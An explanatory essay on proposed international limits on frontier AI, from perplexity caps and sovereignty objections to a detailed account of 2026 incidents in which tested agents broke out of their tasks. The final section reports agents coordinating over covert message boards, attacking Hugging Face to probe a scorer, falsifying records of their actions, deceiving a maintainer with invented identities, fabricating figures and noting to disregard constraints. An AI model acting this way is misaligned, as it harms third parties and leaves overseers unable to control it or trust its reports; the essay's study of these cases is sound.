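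OpenAI's history shows how large the gap can be. As Mowshowitz reads the company's graph, GPT-5.2 had only slightly better pre-training than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Most of the progress came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. If governments had frozen log-perplexity slightly below GPT-4's 0.91 in 2023, they would have allowed nearly all of it. The graph may mislead somewhat, since the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that its shape is partly an artefact of measurement and OpenAI admits that it had little test data. Even so, a limit on log-perplexity would clearly miss progress made after pre-training, and Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to cover it.

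Stein-Perlman would rather limit AI research itself, with caps on compute or mandatory delays before deployment. If companies stop training but keep discovering better methods, they can make a sudden leap when the limit lifts, and so can anyone who steals the methods. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, is more favourable and calls perplexity a natural metric to track and build limits around. For now, perplexity seems more suitable as a shared warning signal than as the only metric in a law.

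### Too weak or too early

Pachocki writes that he doesn't know which abilities will emerge between 0.68 and 0.70, and that developers may not be testing for them. Supporters of prohibition can use this against him, since it is close to their own argument for stopping now. The best reply is that a perplexity limit, unlike an if-then commitment about a particular weapon, doesn't require anyone to know which ability comes next. Developers could set the limit well before the range that worries them, though they would still have to guess how far before.

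The conditions for lifting a limit are at least as difficult. Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or is likely to find out soon. If a treaty required such evidence, the conditional limit could last for decades and in effect be a prohibition. If it required only "a successor to chain-of-thought monitors", a company could present a slightly better monitor and resume development. Advocates of conditional limits can let outside evaluators decide, but the evaluators would need a standard of proof that doesn't exist yet.

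Manheim wants all training to stop until there are agreed rules. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence while it tries to lead by example on safety, and calls its standards "woefully inadequate". He also notes that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its call to pace the frontier did not describe its own plans for developing or releasing models. Amodei could answer that a slowdown by Anthropic alone would mostly benefit its competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in the summer, but neither has promised to wait indefinitely for the others.

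Opponents of limits see the same companies as self-serving. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out the tension in Amodei publishing his September essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that some readers took the essay for marketing, and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to preserve American dominance and hold back China's AI development.

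A rule can be good even if a company profits from it. Pachocki's common limit would bind the leaders first, since they are closest to it, and would let weaker competitors catch up as far as the limit. Publishing the perplexity figures also put OpenAI at some disadvantage, because competitors now know more about its progress. The Chinese complaint is harder to dismiss, since Amodei openly wants the United States to keep its lead during any slowdown. President Trump wants to keep the lead without slowing down, and said that "whoever wins AI wins" when he rejected Amodei's proposal.

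Other critics can reasonably say that a limit is premature when its main advocate hasn't proposed a number and developers can't yet compare their scores. Elon Musk, who had endorsed Amodei's essay, also doubted that research would slow down but thought companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Supporters of a limit can reply that agreeing on a measure takes time, and there may not be much time left if Pachocki is right about 2027. Companies can publish their scores before anyone agrees on a limit, as Microsoft has done. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to do the same, but thinks securities law may make that risky until the quiet period after its share sale ends on 14 December.

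## The case against international limits

Opponents of international limits disagree about what AI is. The Trump administration calls it the greatest technological change since the Industrial Revolution and wants the United States to lead it. Two Princeton computer scientists expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, and people to stay in charge of it. Others mainly distrust the companies or governments that limits would empower. Some want far stricter regulation, but aimed at the harms AI already causes.

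### Sovereignty and the race with China

On 23 September 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence". "Superintelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general, so the refusal covers ordinary AI too. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, President Trump had proposed the name a day earlier because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake".

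Kratsios wants elected legislators to regulate AI for their own people. Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* reports that he accepts international dialogue but sees no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures. This argument is serious because a global regulator would answer to no electorate, and every country would have to live with any bad rule it made. Under national laws, countries can make different mistakes and copy whichever country does best.

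Trump's own objection is that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China, a warning he has made repeatedly, as Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) notes. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called AI "almost completely good" and said its "bad elements" needed careful management, but opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

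The US government also has a commercial interest in opposing international limits. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) told foreign delegates that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms, and that more than three quarters of them live outside the United States. A government whose companies have so many foreign users would rather other countries bought American AI than helped regulate it.

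The usual reply to the sovereignty argument is that the danger crosses borders. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*, told the same Council meeting that AI operating outside human control is a danger "none can contain alone", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). OpenAI's agents have already hacked into an Australian government portal. Australia can regulate what OpenAI sells to Australians, but its voters have no say over tests OpenAI runs on servers in America.

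Sovereignty is also a weaker objection to a treaty than to a world regulator, because the United States could decline to join a treaty or leave it later. The administration signs international agreements on AI when they suit it. On 15 November it joined nine partner countries in a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this.

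A limit that bound only American companies would help China in its rivalry with the United States, but one that bound both countries equally need not, provided each could check that the other was complying. Such checks are difficult. China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). This is weak evidence of what limits it would accept, because China gives up nothing by supporting oversight while the United States refuses it.

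### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton make the best-developed case against drastic limits in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. A "normal" technology can still have large effects, since they also apply the term to electricity and the internet. They consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

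Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because a new ability has to pass through several stages first. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then build products with it, organisations decide whether to adopt them, and use gradually spreads. Each stage has its own speed limit. A model might learn to assess benefit claims within weeks of training, but a ministry would still need to buy a product built on it, test it on old cases, change its procedures and perhaps wait for a new law. The two expect people to remain in charge throughout, with controlling AI becoming a growing part of people's jobs.

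This is their median forecast, and they attach no probabilities to it. In Persuasion (2026), Narayanan's interviewer recalls a 2017 prediction that robots would be building skyscrapers within eighteen months, and agrees that such forecasts were silly. But the interviewer objects that a change on the scale of electricity still seems rather abnormal, even if it takes decades.

Slow adoption doesn't protect against criminals, who can use AI without going through a procurement process. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience to counter misuse, meaning society's ability to withstand an attack and recover from it. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their May 2026 essay for the Knight Institute, compares resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous abilities from spreading.

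Opponents of international limits argue that nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The main techniques for building AI, by contrast, are public, and openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep an AI capability scarce, a government would therefore have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps even customers' access to closed ones. It would have to do so again for each new generation of models, permanently expanding its power over what people may research and publish. If somebody then found a much cheaper way to train models, the controls could fail all at once, with no other defences in place.

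Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of resilience is software security. Automated tools have long been able to find flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders used these tools to repair their own systems, which they could access more easily than attackers could. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the internet's early years were rough and that teenagers took down major websites. To guard against biological attacks, they propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

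Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger against limits on the spread of AI than against limits on development. A finished model is easy to copy, but training the example model took 16,000 advanced chips, which inspectors can count. Resilience also takes time to build, and limits could provide some of that time. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders a head start. They also concede that the US government has done little to build resilience so far. Resilience itself requires some international cooperation, because an attacker can order DNA from a country that doesn't screen orders.

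### What the 2026 incidents changed

The Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents did not fit this view well, because the agents caused trouble during testing, before anyone had adopted them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also acknowledge that they had underestimated how unevenly AI's abilities develop, and so how fast it could improve at hacking.

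They still think known methods of control, such as properly isolating the agents, would have prevented the break-in, though more capable agents will need better methods. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also want more research on control, and standards for how AI companies organise themselves, as a way to "pace the frontier". This brings them fairly close to Amodei's plan, but they would rather address specific risks, starting with cyberattacks, than treat every disobedient agent as a potential catastrophe.

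They think the incidents also support their claim that problems will show up gradually. The agents were bad at hiding what they did, and people noticed the behaviour long before it did serious harm. But early warnings are useful only if the next problem isn't much larger than the last. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* takes a darker view of the same incident, arguing that a model that can escape its test environment could eventually copy its weights and set itself up elsewhere on the internet.

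Narayanan seems to recognise this. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the "normal technology" framework is right unless and until some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement. The argument therefore depends on how likely a discontinuity is. In a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave a roughly 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would make AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, put the chance above 50%. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that both thought even the lower figure called for a serious plan. These are personal judgements, but someone who accepts Erdil's estimate can't safely prepare only for AI as a normal technology.

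Some people reject the view that AI is a normal technology and still oppose slowing down. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, calls it "deeply wrong" to view AI as merely a new tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. But it suggests that their policy conclusions may be right, because the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their means of attack. Since the two essays rest on nearly opposite beliefs about the technology, evidence that AI is abnormal would refute Narayanan and Kapoor's argument but support the reply's.

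### Who gains power from a limit

Many opponents suspect that leading companies want limits to shut out competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation in 2023 against the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta had its own commercial reasons to defend open-weight models.

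The cost of complying with a treaty could weigh more heavily on small companies than on large ones. If a treaty required $20 million worth of tests and audits for each frontier model, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of that revenue to comply for one model, while a start-up that had raised $100 million would spend a fifth of its funding.

Something like this happened after the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used for purposes such as advertising and measuring visits. A week after enforcement began, sites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They tended to keep the biggest ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, largely to the benefit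 of Google and Facebook. Most of the effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising.

The study shows that a rule aimed partly at large companies can strengthen them, at least for a while. This finding applies best to licences and audits, which cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one. A ceiling on training stops the leading developers first, but it can also protect them. If models trained before the treaty stay legal, as under the MIRI draft, their owners keep a product that nobody else is allowed to build.

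Open-weight developers object that a cautious regulator will be stricter with open models because nobody can recall published weights. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and a founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing would concentrate power among the few who kept access. Supporters of limits can answer that most open-weight models would fall below a high threshold. Howard's argument still applies if the threshold is as low as the MIRI draft's.

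International limits might keep poorer countries behind in AI. Biden-era export rules put India in a "second tier" for American AI technology, as Kratsios complained in Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. The MIRI draft would normally deny AI chips to any state that stayed outside the treaty. Unlike Kratsios, a defence and technology adviser writing in The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* argues that India should join any open framework, but make its support for oversight conditional on fair access to computing power and models. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty contains a similar bargain, under which states that give up nuclear weapons keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology.

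Staying out of a treaty wouldn't give poorer countries much influence either. UN Secretary-General António Guterres cited the same worry in arguing for global governance, warning that AI's future can't be left to "a handful of countries" or "a few billionaires".

A limit might also leave the strongest systems to governments. If states barred companies from building them but exempted their own security agencies, the result would probably be worse than the present market. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, points out in an interview with Persuasion that the US government can't normally wiretap an American's phone without a warrant. But an agency with a very capable model could learn a great deal from data it already holds or can lawfully buy. This is a good reason to apply any limit to governments too, although military secrecy would make their compliance the hardest to check.

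### What early rules cost

When a rule keeps products from being launched, the loss is hard to see. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tried to measure it in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, which followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. After the EU's privacy law took effect, about a third of the available apps left the store, and the number of new apps fell by half over the following quarters. Using an economic model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them, the researchers estimated that the law reduced both the use of apps and their value to consumers by about a third in the long run.

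The privacy law's effect is hard to separate from other changes that affected the whole store at about the same time, such as Google's removal of poor apps. The estimate also leaves out whatever people gained in privacy. More importantly, the law applied to huge numbers of small developers, for whom a legal review might cost more than an app earned. An international limit on frontier models would apply directly to perhaps a few dozen companies, and they wouldn't give up a business worth billions because of paperwork. The main loss would be the models they didn't train and everything others would have built on them. No study of app stores can measure that loss, which could be proportionally larger or smaller than a third.

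Medicine is where delay could cost most. Cancer kills about ten million people a year. Suppose a one-year pause in frontier AI put off by a year new treatments that would have prevented a tenth of those deaths. The pause would then cost a million lives. But by the arithmetic that advocates of prohibition use, reducing the risk of human extinction by one part in 8,000 would save just as many:

8,000,000,000 × (1 ÷ 8,000) = 1,000,000

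Someone who believes that a year's pause would cut existential risk by a tenth of a percentage point should therefore accept the pause, since it would save eight million lives in expectation. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation, arguing in an essay listed in *At a glance*, the guide to their work, that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to inform policy. If they are right, the calculation can neither justify a pause nor show that its harms would outweigh its benefits.

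The argument that limits would delay benefits such as cures is also hard to reconcile with the argument that AI will be adopted slowly. If hospitals and drug companies need decades to make full use of AI, they have years of work left with existing models, and a short pause in developing new ones would delay them less. If new models would produce cures almost immediately, the economy is adapting much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

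Early rules can also restrict the wrong thing. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software because it feared criminals would use it to hide their messages, and it opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions, and encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible. Had the restrictions lasted, they would have weakened the security they were supposed to protect. Narayanan and Kapoor use this history to warn against assuming that each new technology needs extraordinary controls.

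Encryption is a reassuring example, though, because the government had time to change its mind. People can lift a mistaken limit on AI, though not without some harm, but they may be unable to correct a mistaken decision to build a system they can't control. This difference is a reason for caution only if such a system is a realistic possibility, so it won't persuade someone who considers the idea of superintelligence incoherent.

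The argument that limits are premature also has a political version. A pause before the public sees the danger might collapse under pressure and make the next one harder to win. The line "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake" introduces Patel's episode with Erdil and Kokotajlo. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks there may be no time to wait. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. Mowshowitz also reports that Christiano would pause progress in frontier algorithms until security and alignment catch up.

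A middle course is to build the means of regulating AI before deciding what to regulate. LawAI, a research institute on AI law, supports this approach and calls it optionality. LawAI assumes that AI could transform society within ten years but that nobody knows which dangers or benefits it will bring. *Radical Optionality* adds that waiting for certainty is also risky. Governments could hire experts, require companies to share information and write emergency powers without yet stopping any training run. This largely answers the worry about premature limits, although anyone who fears the growth of the state would still worry about the emergency powers.

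Waiting might lead to harsher rules. A former OpenAI safety employee warns in DT Next's *The fix isn't hard* that if companies don't act, public backlash may bring outright bans. Opponents who care mostly about costs might do better to accept a moderate limit now.

### Critics who want strict rules for present harms

Other critics want AI companies strictly regulated but think superintelligence is the wrong reason to do it. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had together written a well-known critique of language models, published a reply. They blamed the people and companies that deploy AI for harms including the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, fake media and the concentration of power. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and models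 and to be responsible for making their tools safe.

Some of these critics think talk of superintelligence helps the companies. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes a story in which a godlike AI is inevitable and only its makers can keep humanity safe from it. People who believe this story are likely to let the makers help write the rules. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) argues that the word "rogue" treats software as a person and obscures other important issues, including what many security experts see as a company's failure to secure its own test. The education writer Audrey Watters said in a November talk, *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, that even "normal" is too kind a word for AI.

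*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, then answered questions about their concerns. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern.

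That is good evidence about how the public responds during a survey, but legislators have limited time and may behave differently. The EU postponed its rules for loan and hiring software but not those for the largest models. This looks like the distraction the critics fear, though the stated reason was missing technical standards. A law can cover both kinds of harm, as the EU's does. The critics' more lasting point is that a treaty on training runs would not help someone wrongly denied a benefit because of an existing model.

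### Objections to any limit and objections to bad ones

Most of these arguments are conditions that a limit would have to meet.

| Argument | What it opposes | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Any international control of AI, as the Trump administration puts it | Nothing, for this administration; for others, a treaty that each state carries out through its own law |
| Rivalry with China | Limits that bind one side, or that nobody can check | Equal limits with reliable checks |
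| Superintelligence is incoherent | Any limit whose purpose is to prevent it | Evidence of a sudden jump in abilities |
| Resilience | Controls on the spread of models as the main defence | A temporary limit that buys time to build defences |
| Entrenchment of leading companies | Licences and audits with high fixed costs | A high threshold, with lighter duties for small developers |
| Exclusion of poorer countries | Chip and model controls without compensation | Guaranteed access to computing power and existing models |
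| State monopoly | Exemptions for governments | A ceiling that also covers military and intelligence agencies |
| Cost and prematurity | Broad or permanent rules based on guesses | Narrow rules with an expiry date and regular review |
| Present harms | Limits that take the place of ordinary regulation | Both kinds of rule |

Only two positions rule out every international limit on AI development. One is the administration's refusal to accept any outside control, which a new president could reverse. The other is the belief, which evidence could change, that AI can't become what such limits are meant to prevent.

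The remaining conditions are hard to meet together. Inspectors would need wide access to data centres, chips and researchers to satisfy Washington that China was complying. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that governments would keep much the same powers.

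## Whether AI systems act outside human control

AI agents repeatedly acted against their developers' wishes in 2026. During security tests, they broke into real companies' systems, tried to deceive real people and altered records of their own actions. As far as is publicly known, people regained control each time. Advocates of prohibition see these incidents as an early form of behavior that people won't be able to stop, while Kapoor and Narayanan mostly see them as the result of companies neglecting known precautions.

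### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident began in July, when OpenAI tested the hacking ability of AI agents. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden text as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart from each other and off the internet. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw didn't allow a break-in.

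Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

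Many of these agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They worked out the hidden texts within hours, but assumed in their reasoning that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject an answer obtained by cheating. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

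If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of the agents used the message board. But of the 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. A company that tests its agents one at a time could miss this behavior.

In their written reasoning, the agents described the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating, and because they tended to help other agents. At least one agent refused. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agent's actions. As far as the investigators could tell, these falsifications were all small trials. When agents gave a reason for tampering, they said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. That is somewhat reassuring, although a falsified record would mislead a human reader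 too.

The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did, but weaker evidence of what they might do next. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, but OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential details. The investigators couldn't run the main model themselves, and they had to use AI tools that were often unreliable to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They did not examine how training produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

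Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose agents had attacked it.

If loss of control means that people cannot stop a system, OpenAI lost control for a few days at most, partly because it hadn't noticed what was happening. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, uses a broader definition, in which people cannot *reliably* direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. July's events fit that definition much better. Some of the argument over whether 2026 saw the first real loss of control is about whether the definition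 should include the word "reliably".

### The British test runs

Later in July, AI agents being tested at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, also attacked people outside their test. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking exercises on simulated networks. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

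In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to press a maintainer into approving the code, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI found no harm from any of the 19 actions, but in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

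The published figures also show how the actions were distributed.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

These percentages are less reliable than they look. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and the runs weren't independent, since one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used. The 44 runs without an unsanctioned action also don't show that the other five models are safe. If each run had a 5% chance of an unsanctioned action, there would still be about a one in ten chance of seeing none in 44 runs.

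AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters and allowed internet access, so the agents didn't have to escape from anything. Nobody had told them not to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve within its rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet say how far the agents treated the maintainer as a real person rather than as part of a fictional exercise.

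### Disclosures by other developers

A second testing organisation reported similar cases on the same day as AISI, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between July and September, all in tests mistakenly connected to the internet. Hindustan Times gives the details. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real business with a name similar to its fictional target's and deleted some of the business's records. An early version of Opus 4.6 read a stranger's personal information after trying and failing to abort. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts and then backed off. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that real systems installed.

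At least two of these look more like accidents than defiance. A model told to attack a fictional company that reaches a real one with a similar name hasn't obviously rejected its instructions. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* describes a similar case from May, in which a Google Gemini model got out of a misconfigured test and into the systems of three companies. It also lists an Anthropic model that sent Philadelphia's police a false anonymous tip about a homicide, which is harder to explain as a configuration error.

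In October, the research company Trajectory Labs tested persistence more directly by telling about 40 agents to obtain the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly telling them never to give up. The agents tried to get into the live website of Epoch AI, which owns the real set of problems, and some posed as its staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents recognised the substitution and went back to the real one. Trajectory Labs says it used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* notes that Epoch AI could not confirm this. The experiment shows what agents may do under such instructions, which few ordinary users would give.

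Some of OpenAI's later disclosures began with more ordinary requests. When a user asked for a company's earnings figures, the model used other people's access credentials without permission, still couldn't get the figures, and made them up. In another case, a model summarising its work so that it could continue later wrote in the summary that it should disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances of this. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* also reports OpenAI's caution that these cases don't show how often its models misbehave.

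The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March, according to Hindustan Times. This increase of about 8% came during a month when journalists were looking for such stories and more people were using agents. A count of reports can't separate those causes from a change in the models. It is also a poor measure of severity, since an agent that deletes a file may count the same as one that attacks a company.

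### Careless containment, persistence or a drive for power

People explain these incidents in three ways. Developers may have failed to contain their agents, agents may have pursued their tasks beyond what anyone had permitted, or agents may have been seeking power. Seeking power would mean acquiring far more access and resources than the task needs and trying to keep them.

There is strong evidence that AI systems have been poorly contained. Agents at OpenAI had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and one had gained administrator access to a shared system by 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the UN panel's finding that network isolation,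 credential handling, monitoring and response all failed at once. Anthropic and Google accidentally left tests connected to the internet, and AISI did so deliberately.

Poor containment explains how the agents could do these things, but the second explanation best explains why they tried. AISI says its agents were trying to complete the task they had been set. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted.

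OpenAI moved towards the same view. Its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first treated the break-in as a security problem and later concluded that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company now regards the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security.

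Persistence doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior. To help the others, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own scores. No person had given them that collective goal. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a paper from the European think tank cep, therefore argues that reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the intended work, is only part of the explanation. After OpenAI found and reset one of the message boards, a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. cep adds that this model had trained on data that included the agents' earlier messages, so it may have learned the behavior from them.

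This is also the best evidence for the third explanation. The agents recruited others, delegated work, gained control of shared systems and tried to hide what they had done, as a system seeking power probably would. In December 2025, researchers working with ROME, a model linked to Alibaba, reported that it had tried to mine cryptocurrency without authorisation, which looks more like acquiring resources than finishing a task.

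However, the agents at OpenAI seem to have sought access only to learn about the scorer. Their activity at Hugging Face dropped sharply after they found nothing useful about it, which we would not expect if access itself were the aim. But many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time for unknown reasons, which may also explain the drop. On balance, the incidents strongly support the first two explanations together and only weakly support the third.

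That is not clearly reassuring. Even if an agent has no general drive for power, more computing power, access and time before someone shuts it down would help it with a hard enough task. The UN panel separates this problem from ordinary error for a similar reason. Making a system more capable usually helps if its mistakes come from a lack of knowledge, but it can also make the system better at pursuing the wrong goal.

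Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was more alarmed. In a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence, she called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". A reader replied that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete the task. That explanation and Cotra's warning could both be right.

The explanations point to different rules. If the only problem is weak containment, a technical standard for isolating tests might be enough. If agents also exceed their permissions to complete tasks, developers also have to change how they train models, and a rule that applies only at release comes too late. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* links this to an older division in AI safety research, between making systems pursue the intended goals and controlling them from outside even if they don't.

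### From tests to ordinary use

Most of the serious incidents happened under conditions that customers never see. The main model in the July attack was an internal research model running with reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI concludes in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the attack as unsafe. Nobody outside the company seems to have confirmed this, but it is plausible because the attack was large and the agents wrote openly about what they were doing.

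According to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), all the large US banks use AI agents, in areas including payments and wealth management, and none has so far had such an incident. The banks have since restricted what agents can access and how long they can run. The lack of incidents is some evidence against the idea that any agent given a difficult job will soon act outside human control. But banks watch their systems more closely than most businesses do, and they generally ask agents to process payments rather than break into systems.

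The gap between tests and ordinary use is also less reassuring for frontier developers. The Hugging Face attack came from the kind of internal environment where they use their best models before release. If the example model did the same on its developer's servers, safeguards on the public version would not stop it.

Developers have generally rated the risk from their own models as low. In autumn 2025, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing significantly to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. That rating concerned an older model and predates the incidents. Developers also have an interest in giving low ratings, although Anthropic has published much that reflects badly on its models. The rating and the incidents are compatible, because a model can break rules often and still be too weak to cause a catastrophe.

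AI systems cannot yet carry on AI research without people, which also limits the danger for now. A system that could build better successors on its own would leave people much less time to notice and fix problems. Even Pachocki and Amodei, who both worry about this, treat it as still to come, though Pachocki's warning about 2027 suggests that it could come soon.

### Expert judgement

The incidents can't show how likely a much worse one is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently, but were getting better at some of them, such as working autonomously. It also found that experts disagreed widely about how likely a permanent escape was. The Hugging Face attack five months later showed more coordination between agents than many people had expected, but it doesn't clearly contradict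 the report, since the agents never came close to permanent independence.

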